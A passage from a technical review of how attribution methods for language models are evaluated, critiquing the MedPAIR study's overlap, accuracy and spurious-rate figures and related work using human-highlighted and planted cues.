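The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does not require choosing k. The curve shows how many relevant and irrelevant sentences are included as the cut-off moves down the ranking. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking has an expected area of 0.5 for any k and d. Counting only the highly relevant sentences as relevant gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. Leave-one-out orders 4 pairs correctly and ties 2, for an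 area of 5/6, or 0.83. The surrogate orders 3 correctly, ties S3 with S2, and ranks the flight sentence above both S1 and S5, for an area of 3.5/6, or 0.58.

Spearman rank correlation, which the LDS also uses, can take account of all three grades of relevance. Tied sentences get their average rank. Kappa can also compare a ranking with the experts if the k highest-scoring sentences count as marked. When both sides mark exactly k sentences, the formula for kappa simplifies to

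κ = (overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d)

so in this case kappa is just top-k overlap corrected for chance.

| | Leave-one-out | Surrogate | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 78% | 67% | 60% |
| ROC area | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation with labels | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0 |
| LDS (no labels needed) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0 |

Leave-one-out agrees more closely with the experts than the surrogate does in all four comparisons, even though it describes the model less accurately. As measured by the LDS, the surrogate predicts the effects of joint deletions much better. Its scores correctly reflect that the model gives the flight as much weight as the calf, but the experts do not weight them equally, so its agreement with them is lower. Leave-one-out gives the flight a zero only because the calf can replace it.

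DeYoung and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They scored individual tokens by attention and by LIME, a deletion-based method. They measured agreement with human labels by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the cut-off moves down the ranking. Attention scores agreed with the labels better than LIME scores did on five of the seven datasets, but on all seven, removing the tokens LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing those attention ranked highest. On film reviews, agreement was 0.42 for attention and 0.28 for LIME, while the average drop in probability was 0.13 for attention and 0.19 for LIME.

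The models were small classifiers from 2019 or earlier, and a deletion test favours LIME, which is built on deletions. On Evidence Inference, neither attention nor LIME found tokens that mattered much. Even so, judging the methods only by agreement with people would usually have favoured attention, while judging them only by the effect of deletion would always have favoured LIME.

### When the measures mislead

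When sentences tie at a score of zero, which also happens with LASSO, the result depends on the order in which the software lists them. If it keeps their original order, the flight sentence takes third place in the leave-one-out ranking, and the overlap is 67% instead of 78%. Averaging over all ways of breaking the tie is easy and gives a reproducible number. Spearman correlation handles ties, but because people use only a few grades, a ranking of the vignette's sentences that had no ties and was fully consistent with the labels would reach only 0.89.

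Graded labels are a more serious difficulty because the result can depend on the cut-off for relevance. If "low relevance" counts as relevant, the sentence about the flight joins the other three and k becomes 4. The surrogate then has an overlap of 100% and an ROC area of 1.0, while leave-one-out gets 83% and 0.75. The overlap expected by chance is 80%. The surrogate now does better than leave-one-out, reversing the earlier result, although the experts' opinions and the scores are the same. Researchers who collect graded labels should therefore report the result for each possible cut-off.

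Sentence position can also produce agreement. Case descriptions usually open with the patient's age and main complaint, and both experts and models may give early sentences more weight. Picking the first three sentences of the vignette gives an overlap of 67%, the same as the surrogate. Ranking sentences by position alone, and separately by length, would show how much of a method's agreement position or length could explain.

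ROC area can be high even when the top-ranked sentences are all irrelevant. If a note has 100 sentences and the only two relevant ones rank 10th and 11th, the ROC area is 0.91 because both rank above most of the irrelevant sentences. But the top-2 overlap is zero, and a clinician who reads only the few highest-scoring sentences would miss both relevant ones.

F1 scores also need to be compared with chance. Chouhan and Gertz (2025), in *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, ranked the sentences of each note by similarity to the patient's question and tried several cut-offs on the 20 development cases. Taking the top ten sentences gave an F1 of 0.50 for essential sentences, compared with 0.49 for selecting every sentence. When supplementary sentences also counted as relevant, selecting every sentence did slightly better than taking the top ten, with an F1 of 0.60 compared with 0.58.

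The chance level also depends on how researchers prepare the text. The average ArchEHR-QA excerpt has 25.7 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential, so the top-k overlap expected by chance is about 26%. But Soni and Demner-Fushman had removed paragraphs in which every sentence was irrelevant. Putting 20 irrelevant sentences back would lower chance to about 14%. A method that gave them all low scores would keep the same overlap and appear further above chance.

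An average over cases of different lengths mixes different chance levels. A random ranking has an expected overlap with the labels of 60% when 3 of a case's 5 sentences are relevant, but only 10% when 4 of 40 are. If one study uses mostly short cases and another mostly long ones, their raw overlaps can't be compared. In the ERASER results, random scores had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.594 on a dataset of short common-sense questions, so a value of 0.5 would be far above chance on Evidence Inference but below chance on the common-sense questions.

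Pooling the sentences of all cases before calculating the ROC area can show agreement that doesn't exist within any case. Suppose every sentence in the short case scores 2 and every sentence in the long case scores 0.1. The scores don't distinguish between sentences within a case, so the ROC area for each case is 0.5. Pooled, the 45 sentences give an area of 0.69, because the short case has both higher scores and a larger share of relevant sentences. Log-odds scores often differ in size between cases because they depend on how certain the model is. It is safer to calculate agreement within each case, correct it for that case's chance level and then average over the cases.

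## Do attribution rankings match physician trainees' labels on medical questions?

In MedPAIR, Hao and colleagues measured the top-k overlap between ContextCite scores and the sentences physician trainees had marked as highly relevant in medical exam questions. The overlap was 65.9% for Llama-70B, 56.2% for Qwen-14B and 44.9% for Qwen-72B. They conclude that models often disagree with trainees about relevance.

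Hao and colleagues released the MedPAIR study in May 2025 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that November. All the MedPAIR figures below are for models from 2024 and early 2025. A limited search found no replication on newer models.

### The questions and the trainees

The questions come from four existing collections:

- MMLU, a broad exam benchmark with 272 questions in its medical part. Hao and colleagues call this part "precision medicine", but it appears to be what Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, call "professional medicine".
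- Medbullets, with 298 questions in the style of the later US licensing exams.
- JAMA Clinical Challenge, with 1,034 difficult real cases from a medical journal.
- MedXpertQA, with 2,450 very hard questions that offer ten answer options.

The team randomly drew 2,000 questions, 250 each from MMLU and Medbullets and 750 each from JAMA and MedXpertQA. They recruited 36 trainees, mostly third- or fourth-year medical students. For each question, a trainee chose an answer and then labelled every sentence of the case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. Each question took 3.28 minutes on average. The cases average 21 sentences, so trainees spent roughly nine seconds per sentence, including the time to read the case and answer the question.

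At least three trainees worked on each question. The team kept only the 2,918 of 6,224 sets of labels that came from trainees who had chosen the correct answer. This left 1,404 questions, with an average of about two sets each. The team dropped another 104 questions because every sentence was highly relevant, so there was nothing to remove. Of the final 1,300 questions, 193 came from MMLU, 207 from Medbullets, 582 from JAMA and 318 from MedXpertQA.

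The filter makes sense, since a trainee who got the diagnosis wrong may also have misjudged the findings. But it also removes the hardest questions. It removed 432 of the 750 questions in MedXpertQA and 43 of the 250 in Medbullets.

Some of the remaining labels probably come from lucky guesses. Trainees answered 23.5% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly. If they either knew the answer or picked one of the ten options at random, they would have known the answer to about 15% of the questions and guessed another 8.5% correctly, so more than a third of their correct answers would be guesses. The real share may well be lower, because trainees could skip questions and reported skipping about a fifth of them.

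The instructions also cause some disagreement with attribution scores. Trainees had to give low relevance to a finding that only rules out another diagnosis. If the vignette about the breathless woman also included a sentence reporting a normal temperature, that sentence would get low relevance because it mainly counts against pneumonia. But a model that has to choose between "pulmonary embolism" and "pneumonia" might rely on it heavily. A faithful attribution score would then be high, and the comparison would count it as an error.

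### From several opinions to one label

Hao and colleagues combine the labels by averaging them, although they describe the result as a majority vote. "High" counts as 1, "low" as 0.5 and "irrelevant" as 0. A sentence is highly relevant if its average is above 0.66, irrelevant if it is below 0.33, and of low relevance in between. The paper also lists the result for each combination of labels, and three entries contradict these thresholds.

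| Trainees' labels | Average | Label under the thresholds | Label in the published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low, low | 0.67 | High | High |
| High, irrelevant, irrelevant | 0.33 | Low | Irrelevant |
| Low, low, irrelevant | 0.33 | Low | Irrelevant |
| Low, irrelevant (two trainees) | 0.25 | Irrelevant | Low |

The first row, unlike the contradictions, affects which sentences count as highly relevant, because it gives that label to a sentence that two of three trainees rated low. Suppose each trainee independently has a 30% chance of marking a sentence "high" and a 40% chance of marking it "low". A majority rule would label the sentence highly relevant 22% of the time, while the averaging rule would do so 36% of the time. The averaging rule therefore makes highly relevant sentences more common, which also raises the overlap that a random ranking would reach.

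Many questions had only one or two usable sets of labels, so there was often no majority. The paper does not report how often trainees agreed about individual sentences. In a survey after the study, 72% of respondents said they were moderately confident in their labels, and 59% found the task moderately ambiguous. Hao and colleagues call the labels a "gold standard" in the main text but describe them in the appendix as approximations based on consensus, which seems more accurate.

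### How much did the rankings overlap?

The team prompted the three open models to give only the letter of the answer, so the scores apply to the choice itself. ContextCite scores measure the effects of deleting sentences, although the paper describes them as approximating the model's attention.

GPT-4o is a closed model, so the team instead asked it to label the sentences itself. They gave it the same instructions as the trainees three times and took the majority label for each sentence. These self-reports are not attribution scores, since a model can label a sentence relevant without having used it. GPT-4o could also mark any number of sentences, whereas the trainees' labels determined how many ContextCite selected.

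| Overlap with trainees' labels (%) | MMLU | JAMA | Medbullets | MedXpertQA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, ContextCite | 70.7 | 62.1 | 66.6 | 69.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-14B, ContextCite | 56.9 | 59.1 | 53.9 | 51.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen-72B, ContextCite | 26.9 | 45.5 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o, self-reported | 50.5 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 47.7 |

The differences between the models are too large to be sampling noise. With 1,300 questions, the standard error of each overall figure is below one percentage point. Model size doesn't explain the differences either, since Qwen-72B is about as large as Llama-70B and much larger than Qwen-14B.

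The strangest figure is Qwen-72B's 26.9% on MMLU. Perhaps the model was so certain of its answers that deleting sentences barely changed them, so the scores were close to zero and their order was nearly random. Its 89.3% accuracy on MMLU fits that explanation, but Llama-70B answered 77.9% correctly and had its highest overlap on the same set. A poor surrogate fit could also produce a nearly random ranking, but the paper reports neither an LDS nor the number of masks. Hao and colleagues warn that ContextCite scores don't always capture how relevant a sentence was to the model's decision.

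### Is 65.9% high or low?

How far Llama-70B is above chance depends on the share of sentences the trainees marked as highly relevant, which the paper does not report. If they marked 60% of the sentences, a random ranking would also reach 60%, and Llama-70B would be only slightly better than chance. The next table uses the chance-corrected agreement measure from the previous section and assumes that every case has the same share of highly relevant sentences.

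| Share of sentences marked highly relevant | Llama-70B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 45% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.38 |

So the same published results could mean fairly good agreement for all three models, or agreement worse than chance for two of them. In 104 of the 1,404 questions, every sentence was highly relevant, which weakly suggests that the share is not tiny, though those may have been mostly short cases.

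Whatever the chance level is, at least one of the Llama-70B and Qwen-72B rankings is related to the trainees' labels. All three models had the same questions, labels and number of top sentences to pick, so chance is the same for all of them. Llama-70B and Qwen-72B differ by 21 points, so they cannot both be at chance.

Hao and colleagues treat the model's k highest-scoring sentences as highly relevant, where k is the number of sentences marked relevant, but it is also unclear whether k includes sentences of low relevance. In the one case they print in full, about a 29-year-old woman with low back pain, trainees labelled the four sentences high, low, low and irrelevant, while Llama-70B's scores became high, high, high and low. If k counted only highly relevant sentences, the model would have had one "high" instead of three. Three is consistent with a k that also counts sentences of low relevance.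 A random ranking would then put the one highly relevant sentence in the top three 75% of the time, compared with 25% for k = 1. If the team set k this way in every case, chance agreement was higher than the share of highly relevant sentences, which makes 65.9% less impressive.

### Position and length

Trainees and models both gave the highest relevance to the start of the case. Average ContextCite scores fell from about 0.33 for the opening sentences to 0.22 a tenth of the way through, then stayed between 0.20 and 0.25. GPT-4o also reported the beginning as most relevant, but it marked slightly fewer sentences in the middle as highly relevant than the trainees did.

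The ContextCite curve is an average over many cases, so its flat part doesn't necessarily mean that the method misses how relevance depends on position, which is how Hao and colleagues interpret it. If the decisive finding is in the fifth sentence of one case and the fifteenth of another, the scores can peak sharply in each case and still average out to a flat line.

The shared preference for the opening matters more for the comparison, because picking the first k sentences would probably beat a random ranking. Ties at zero could add to this effect if the software lists tied sentences in their original order. The paper doesn't report how the team handled ties.

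Length could have a similar effect, since highly relevant sentences averaged 21.2 words and the others 15.4. The paper doesn't compare the 65.9% with a ranking by position or length alone.

The highly relevant sentences were also more predictable to a language model. Their average perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, was 48.7, compared with 61.0 for the others. This difference may only reflect their length, since later words in a sentence have more context to predict them from. Perplexity also varied far more within each group than between the two.

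### Labels for the right answer, scores for any answer

The labels come only from trainees who answered correctly, but the paper describes no such filter for the models. Some attribution scores therefore explain a wrong diagnosis, while the labels mark what is relevant to the correct one.

On MedXpertQA, Llama-70B answered 14.9% of the questions correctly with the full case and 21.4% with only its highly relevant sentences, so most of its attribution scores on this set probably explain wrong answers. Even so, its overlap with the trainees' labels was 69.3%, nearly as high as on MMLU, where most of its answers were right. Qwen-72B's overlap was lowest on the set where it was most accurate.

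One possible reason is that the same findings can matter for both the right diagnosis and the wrong one, as breathlessness and low oxygen do for embolism and pneumonia. Another is that MedXpertQA cases are the shortest, averaging 15 sentences compared with 27 for JAMA, so more overlap may be expected by chance. In either case, a high overlap doesn't show that the model reached its answer the way a trainee would.

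An appendix to the paper has a two-by-two grid that sorts cases by whether the model answered correctly and whether its attribution rankings agreed with the trainees' labels, but it gives no counts for the four cells. A simple improvement would be to report the overlap separately for correct and incorrect answers. If the scores reflect how the models reached their answers, the overlap should generally be higher for correct answers.

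The examples of disagreement in the paper are harder to interpret for the same reason. Hao and colleagues report that models gave too much weight to superficial cues, such as an extreme laboratory value irrelevant to the question. In the back pain case, they suggest that Llama-70B overemphasised the sentence about a new job that involves walking several miles a day. Whether this was a mistake depends partly on which of the ten options the model chose, which the paper doesn't report.

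### Removing what the trainees considered unimportant

The team also tested whether the labels were useful by removing every sentence trainees had labelled irrelevant or of low relevance and asking the models to answer again. According to the printed totals, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 73.0% for GPT-4o, from 35.1% to 61.5% for Qwen-72B and from 30.0% to 62.2% for Llama-70B. Qwen-14B barely changed, from 45.0% to 45.7%. Trainees improved from 48.3% to 67.2%, though they answered only 248 of the shortened questions.

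These totals overstate the gains. Before the removal, GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the MMLU questions correctly, 68.5% of JAMA, 74.5% of Medbullets and 16.4% of MedXpertQA. Weighting these scores by each set's share of the 1,300 questions gives 60.7%, not 39.3%, which reduces GPT-4o's gain from 34 points to 12. The same calculation gives 53.1% for Qwen-72B and 44.5% for Llama-70B.

Weighting the four collections by their full sizes (272, 1,034, 298 and 2,450 questions) reproduces the printed totals for three models: 39.3% for GPT-4o, 35.1% for Qwen-72B and 30.1% for Llama-70B. MedXpertQA, by far the hardest set, makes up 60% of the full collections but only about a quarter of the 1,300 questions. Qwen-14B is an exception, because its printed total of 45.0% is much closer to the result for the 1,300 questions (44.5%).

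Correcting the weights may not be enough, because the large models' accuracy before the removal seems to cover a different set of questions from their accuracy after it. GPT-4o's 95.6% on MMLU can be 260 correct answers out of the 272 questions in the full collection. It is not possible with the 193 MMLU questions in MedPAIR, where 184 correct answers would be 95.3% and 185 would be 95.9%. GPT-4o's figures for JAMA and Medbullets also fit the full collections but not the MedPAIR questions. After the removal, all four of its figures fit the MedPAIR questions.

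Most likely, the models answered the full collections before the removal and only the 1,300 selected questions afterwards. Those 1,300 are easier, because at least one trainee had answered each of them correctly. Some of the remaining 12-point gain would then come from leaving out hard questions, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much.

The evidence is even clearer for the trainees. About three trainees answered each MedPAIR question, and at least one of them got it right, so their accuracy on these questions can't be much below a third. Yet the paper reports an accuracy of 23.5% on MedXpertQA before the removal, which must include questions that no trainee got right. On the selected questions alone, trainees gave 2,918 correct answers to 1,404 questions, with about 3.1 trainees per question, so their accuracy was roughly 67%. Their accuracy on the shortened questions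 was 67.2%. The two samples mix the four collections in different proportions, so the match is partly luck, but the trainees may not have benefited from the shorter cases at all.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The text reports a slight decline for Llama-70B on MMLU, but the table shows a rise from 77.9% to 92.2%, the same figure as Qwen-72B's. Llama-70B's four printed results after the removal average 59.9%, not 62.2%.

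### Which selection of sentences helped most?

The team also gave GPT-4o cases shortened in other ways. One version kept only the sentences that GPT-4o itself had labelled as highly relevant. Two others kept only those that ContextCite had ranked highest, one for Qwen-72B and one for Llama-70B. The results for these selections are comparable with one another, assuming they all cover the 1,300 questions. The last column is calculated from the published results for the four sets.

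| Sentences GPT-4o saw | MMLU | JAMA | Medbullets | MedXpertQA | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (probably the full collections) | 95.6 | 68.5 | 74.5 | 16.4 | 60.7 |
| Trainees' selection | 96.4 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 41.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o's own selection | 97.4 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 25.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen-72B's top sentences | 93.8 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 41.0 | 68.6 |
| Llama-70B's top sentences | 93.2 | 69.2 | 74.6 | 38.8 | 66.2 |

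The trainees' selection was the best overall. GPT-4o's own selection did slightly better on MMLU and JAMA but much worse on MedXpertQA. Hao and colleagues write that GPT-4o's labels were the least reliable and sometimes lowered its accuracy, but accuracy rose on all four sets in their table.

More surprisingly, Qwen-72B's top sentences were more useful to GPT-4o than Llama-70B's on every set, even though Qwen-72B's overlap with the trainees was 21 points lower. If agreement with trainees were a good guide to which sentences help answer the question, Llama-70B's sentences should have been more useful. This compares only two models, and GPT-4o may use a case differently from either of them, but it is a reason not to treat the overlap as a measure of quality.

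On MMLU, GPT-4o was less accurate with the sentences ContextCite chose than with the full cases. If the full-case accuracy does come from a harder set of questions, the true loss is probably larger, and the gains of 0.7 and 0.1 points from Llama-70B's selection on JAMA and Medbullets could well be losses.

The experiment also lacks a control that removes the same number of sentences at random, so it is hard to separate the benefit of choosing the right sentences from any effect of a shorter prompt.

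### Can the labels give away the answer?

Suppose the vignette included the sentence "She has had a mild cough for a week." A trainee who thinks the patient has an embolism will probably label the cough as unimportant and the swollen calf as highly relevant, while one who thinks she has pneumonia might do the opposite. The team keeps only the labels of the trainee who chose embolism, so the shortened case contains the calf but not the cough. This makes the correct answer easier to guess, partly because someone who knew it has removed the evidence for pneumonia.

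Less distraction therefore may not explain the whole gain in accuracy. Some of it may come from the trainee's knowledge of the answer, which would not be available for a new patient. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that physicians can't label every case in real time. Even if they could, the problem would remain, because nobody would know which physicians to leave out.

The ContextCite selections have less of this advantage. They depend on Qwen-72B's or Llama-70B's answer, which was often wrong, although the trainees' labels still determined how many sentences to keep. This may explain part of the 4-to-7-point gap between these selections and the trainees'.

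The team already has the data to test directly whether the labels carry information about the answer as well as about relevance. It discarded 3,306 sets of labels from trainees who chose a wrong answer. An experimenter could shorten the cases according to those labels and check whether models then move towards the trainee's wrong answer.

Highly relevant sentences alone don't always seem to be enough to answer the question, either. In the back pain case, the correct answer is right-on-right sacral torsion, a twist of the bone at the base of the spine. Several of the other options differ from it only in side or direction. The one highly relevant sentence gives the patient's age, sex and duration of pain, and none of the four sentences mentions a side. One of the co-authors, a board-certified physician, compared 30 randomly chosen questions with their shortened versions to check whether the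 remaining sentences still led to the answer. The paper describes the kinds of sentence removed based on the trainees' labels, such as repeated details and negative test results, but does not report how many questions passed the check.

### The spurious rate

Removing unimportant sentences sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had relied on spurious information, and they define the spurious rate as

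SR = (questions answered correctly with the full case but incorrectly with the shortened one) / (questions answered correctly with the full case)

| Spurious rate (%) | MMLU | JAMA | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-72B | 2.6 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-70B | 1.6 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 9.8 | 13.9 | 18.5 | 8.8 |

The printed rates probably don't follow the formula. Fifteen of the sixteen match a whole number of questions divided by all the MedPAIR questions in the set, not just those the model first answered correctly. For example, GPT-4o's 4.1% on MedXpertQA is 13 of 318. It answered 131 of these questions correctly with the shortened cases. If it answered about as many correctly with the full cases, the formula would give about 10%. The true rates are therefore probably higher, especially on the hard questions.

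But "spurious" is too strong for what the rate measures, because the removed sentences include low-relevance ones, which by definition may contain minor clues or help rule out alternatives. A model that needs such a clue to choose between two similar diagnoses is using legitimate evidence.

Any edit would also change some answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased one random sentence per case, models changed their diagnoses at rates similar to these, and the smaller model did so more often. The comparison is rough because their study used different questions and counted all changes, not just those from correct to wrong. A fair baseline would be how often a harmless edit of similar size makes correct answers wrong.

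A low spurious rate doesn't prove good reasoning either. Hao and colleagues suggest that a model that answers correctly both times relies on the same information as a human, but it could instead remember the question from its training data or use only one of the remaining sentences.

### The revised analysis

If the printed rates are shares of all questions, 65 of GPT-4o's 1,300 answers went from right to wrong when the team shortened the cases. The net effect depends on how many went from wrong to right, which the paper doesn't report. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which the result stayed the same and checks whether one of these two counts is significantly larger than the other.

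Hao and colleagues use this test in a revised analysis on the project's website, as it stood in August 2026. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when there are many comparisons. They also score every condition on the same 933 questions and count unanswered questions as wrong. This should remove the problem of comparing different questions before and after, so the revised analysis is a better basis than the paper for judging whether shorter cases help.

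The page presents the results as charts without a table, and gives no reason why only 933 of the original 1,300 questions remain. The gain printed for each model is its best accuracy across several selections minus its original accuracy, which tends to overstate the improvement because the results are noisy. Stars mark only significant improvements, not significant losses. A paired test can't show whether the trainees' labels revealed the answer, because the information provided with each question differs between the conditions being compared.

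Evidence from other questions suggests that large gains from removing text are easier to get when a case contains a sentence written to mislead than when it contains only the ordinary details of an exam question. Hong and colleagues added a misleading but irrelevant sentence to medical exam questions, which lowered the accuracy of nine open models by 19 to 32 points. Blocking the models' attention to that sentence restored most of the loss in the four models they tested this way. But when they ran their automatic method for finding and blocking such sentences on unaltered MedQA questions, the accuracy of three models fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points. This doesn't contradict the MedPAIR result, because their method blocks at most one sentence per question, whereas the MedPAIR team often removed many.

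## What do other comparisons with human or planted labels show?

Hao and colleagues did not report what a random ranking would score in MedPAIR, so their overlap figures are hard to interpret. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) scored a random ranking alongside each attribution method. Delaunay compared the methods with words that people had highlighted and, separately, with cues planted in invented patient notes.

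It covers decision models, a type of language model that appeared in September 2026. A decision model takes a description and a question with a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option in one forward pass, without writing any text. This suits deletion methods, because the probability they need is the model's normal output. With the faster models, an explanation based on 512 masks takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. Most of the attribution results come from Tev1-0.8B, a very small model with 0.8 billion parameters.

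### Words that people highlighted

The human labels come from e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For the pair "A man is asleep on a couch" and "A man is running", an annotator might highlight "asleep" and "running". Three people highlighted words in each pair, and Delaunay counted a word as evidence if at least two of them chose it.

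Four methods then scored every word: leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP, and a version of Kernel SHAP that uses log-odds instead of probabilities. Agreement is measured by top-k overlap, where k is the number of highlighted words in the pair, over only the pairs the model classified correctly. The table also shows the average fall in the probability of the model's answer when the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words are removed. Each cell gives the result for a three-way question, then for a yes-or-no question about the same pairs.

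| | Overlap with highlighted words (%) | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 59.1 / 58.3 | 0.59 / 0.47 |
| LIME | 57.5 / 54.8 | 0.66 / 0.57 |
| Kernel SHAP | 56.5 / 52.7 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP on log-odds | 56.5 / 54.9 | 0.66 / 0.50 |
| Random ranking | 21.6 / 22.1 | 0.20 / 0.16 |

All four methods score far above the random ranking, but that ranking is easy to beat because people rarely highlight words such as "a", "is" and "on". Suppose half the words in a pair are like this and nobody highlights them. A ranking that put the other half first, in random order, would have an overlap of about 44% without any information about the evidence. Comparing the methods with a random ranking of only content words would show how much of the remaining agreement comes from finding the right content words.

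Leave-one-out agrees best with people but causes the smallest fall in probability. DeYoung and colleagues saw the same kind of split between attention and LIME in much older models. Leave-one-out may agree best because people highlight the one or two words that decide the answer, and removing those words is enough to change it. Delaunay suggests that Shapley methods spread the credit over other words that occur alongside these words.

 

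This evidence doesn't establish that leave-one-out is the least faithful method, though. When words are instead added back to an empty text in ranked order, leave-one-out raises the probability fastest on e-SNLI, for both questions. The paper states that the other methods also do consistently better when only the top words remain, but its table shows leave-one-out ahead of LIME and the log-odds version on that test for e-SNLI. The gaps in agreement are also small. The attribution experiment used 100 inputs in total across e-SNLI and the patient notes, and the table gives no confidence intervals, so a difference of two or three points could be noise.

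### Labels that did not come from people

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also claim better alignment with human annotations. Their method gives token i the score

score(i) = Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the share of attention flowing from the token to the answer, Sᵢ measures how sharply the answer's log-probability curves as the token's internal representation changes, and Iᵢ is the change in the model's output when the experimenter masks the token.

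They tested it on 2,000 texts, each of which joins a passage from a story summary to a science passage that answers a question. In their example, a passage about a woman returning to her village after a storm is followed by "Photosynthesis primarily occurs in the leaves of the plant, where chloroplasts capture light," and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the team kept those that both had marked. These labels are described as human-annotated in the caption of the results table, but both annotators were language models. The kappa of 0.89 measures agreement between these two models, which may make the same mistakes.

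The team's alignment score is the share of attribution on the marked tokens minus the share on the story passage. HETA's attribution scores cannot be negative, and the shares add up to 1, so the alignment score can be at most 1. But the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10 on four models. These values cannot follow from the printed definition, so the size of HETA's lead is impossible to interpret.

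ContextCite scored between −0.18 and −0.09, but these negative scores don't necessarily mean it failed to find the right passage. Suppose a sentence-level method gives 80% of the credit to the photosynthesis sentence and 20% to the story, and the experimenter spreads each sentence's credit evenly over its words. If two of the 13 words in the photosynthesis sentence are marked, the alignment score is 0.8 × 2/13 − 0.2, or about −0.08, even though the method ranked the right sentence first. A faithful score for that sentence could also be low because a large model can say where photosynthesis happens without reading it.

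In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, by Zhou, Saha and colleagues, experts had judged whether clinical studies were methodologically rigorous, but nobody had labelled which words mattered. A small classifier called BioLinkBERT learned to predict the experts' judgements. The team then asked whether GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) could explain the classifier's predictions on 200 studies.

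GPT-4o first masked each token individually and received the classifier's new output. It then chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask in each of ten further rounds, before giving every token an importance score. The team compared these scores with SHAP and with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the classifier's sensitivity to each token along a path from an empty text to the real one. On a measure of how much the prediction changes when the top tokens are removed, SHAP scored 0.222, integrated gradients 0.225 and GPT-4o at most 0.029. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of at most 0.032 with those of the other two methods.

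GPT-4o therefore did badly even when it was given the results of real deletions, so its relevance labels in MedPAIR, which it gave without such results, call for caution. The two established methods passed the masking test about equally well, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.367 with each other. Two sets of scores can be similarly good at finding influential tokens and still rank many tokens differently, so they could also differ in how well they match an expert.

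### Planted findings in triage notes

Experimenters who plant cues in a text know which parts matter without asking anyone. Delaunay built emergency department notes from templates. Each note contains neutral background and one or two findings that determine how urgently the patient needs care, such as a blood pressure of 68/40. A third of the notes also contain an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, such as one saying that the family is extremely worried and keeps asking staff for help.

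The next table shows which words Tev1-0.8B's attribution scores ranked highest, counting as many top words as there are words in the planted findings. It again covers only correctly classified notes and gives the three-way question first.

| | Share from planted findings (%) | Share from alarming sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 55.1 / 56.1 | 15.9 / 11.6 |
| LIME | 50.0 / 52.0 | 13.2 / 13.0 |
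| Kernel SHAP | 48.3 / 48.7 | 14.4 / 18.9 |
| Kernel SHAP on log-odds | 48.2 / 48.6 | 13.9 / 17.6 |
| Random ranking | 32.5 / 33.5 | 25.9 / 24.9 |

A score of about half may be close to the best possible, because every word in a planted sentence counts as part of the finding, including "the", "has" and "been". In the note the paper prints, two planted sentences make up 19 of the 55 words: the patient has been seizing for over five minutes, and her blood pressure is 68/40 with cold, clammy skin. A method that ranked eight informative words from these sentences first and the other 47 at random would score about 56%.

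The alarming sentences ranked at the top less often than expected by chance. They may have had little influence on the model, or the methods may have failed to detect their influence, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Leaving out misclassified notes also makes the test easier. Tev1-0.8B misclassified about 36% of the full set of notes on the three-way question, typically by rating urgent patients as needing immediate care. A mention of a worried family could cause this error, so the discarded notes would be the most useful ones for testing whether the scores reveal it. If the 100 inputs were split evenly, the figures for alarming sentences come from only about a dozen notes.

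More accurate models did not clearly match the planted findings more closely. On a separate set of 12 notes, the share of top places that matched the planted findings was 49% for Tev1-0.8B, 57% for the 4-billion-parameter Tev1 and 48% for the 9-billion-parameter Clef-Flash. On the full set of notes, these models were right 64%, 98% and 97% of the time, respectively. Twelve notes are too few to rank the models by overlap.

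### Planted rules

The triage notes determine which words are relevant to the correct answer, but not which words the model used, because it could have reached that answer from other words. Another of Delaunay's tests comes much closer to showing which words the model used. The question includes a rule to rate a routine note as "immediate" if it contains an arbitrary code word, such as "velvet". Without the rule, the probability of "immediate" is below 2%. With one code word in the note, it is about 98%, and deleting that word brings it below 1%. The code word has no medical meaning, so medical knowledge can't explain the effect.

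Some rules use two or three code words and so can test the "or" relationship between the flight and the swollen calf on real models. The table gives the share of code words each method placed at the top in cases where the model followed the rule.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71.4% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
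| Any of three | 64.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.1% |
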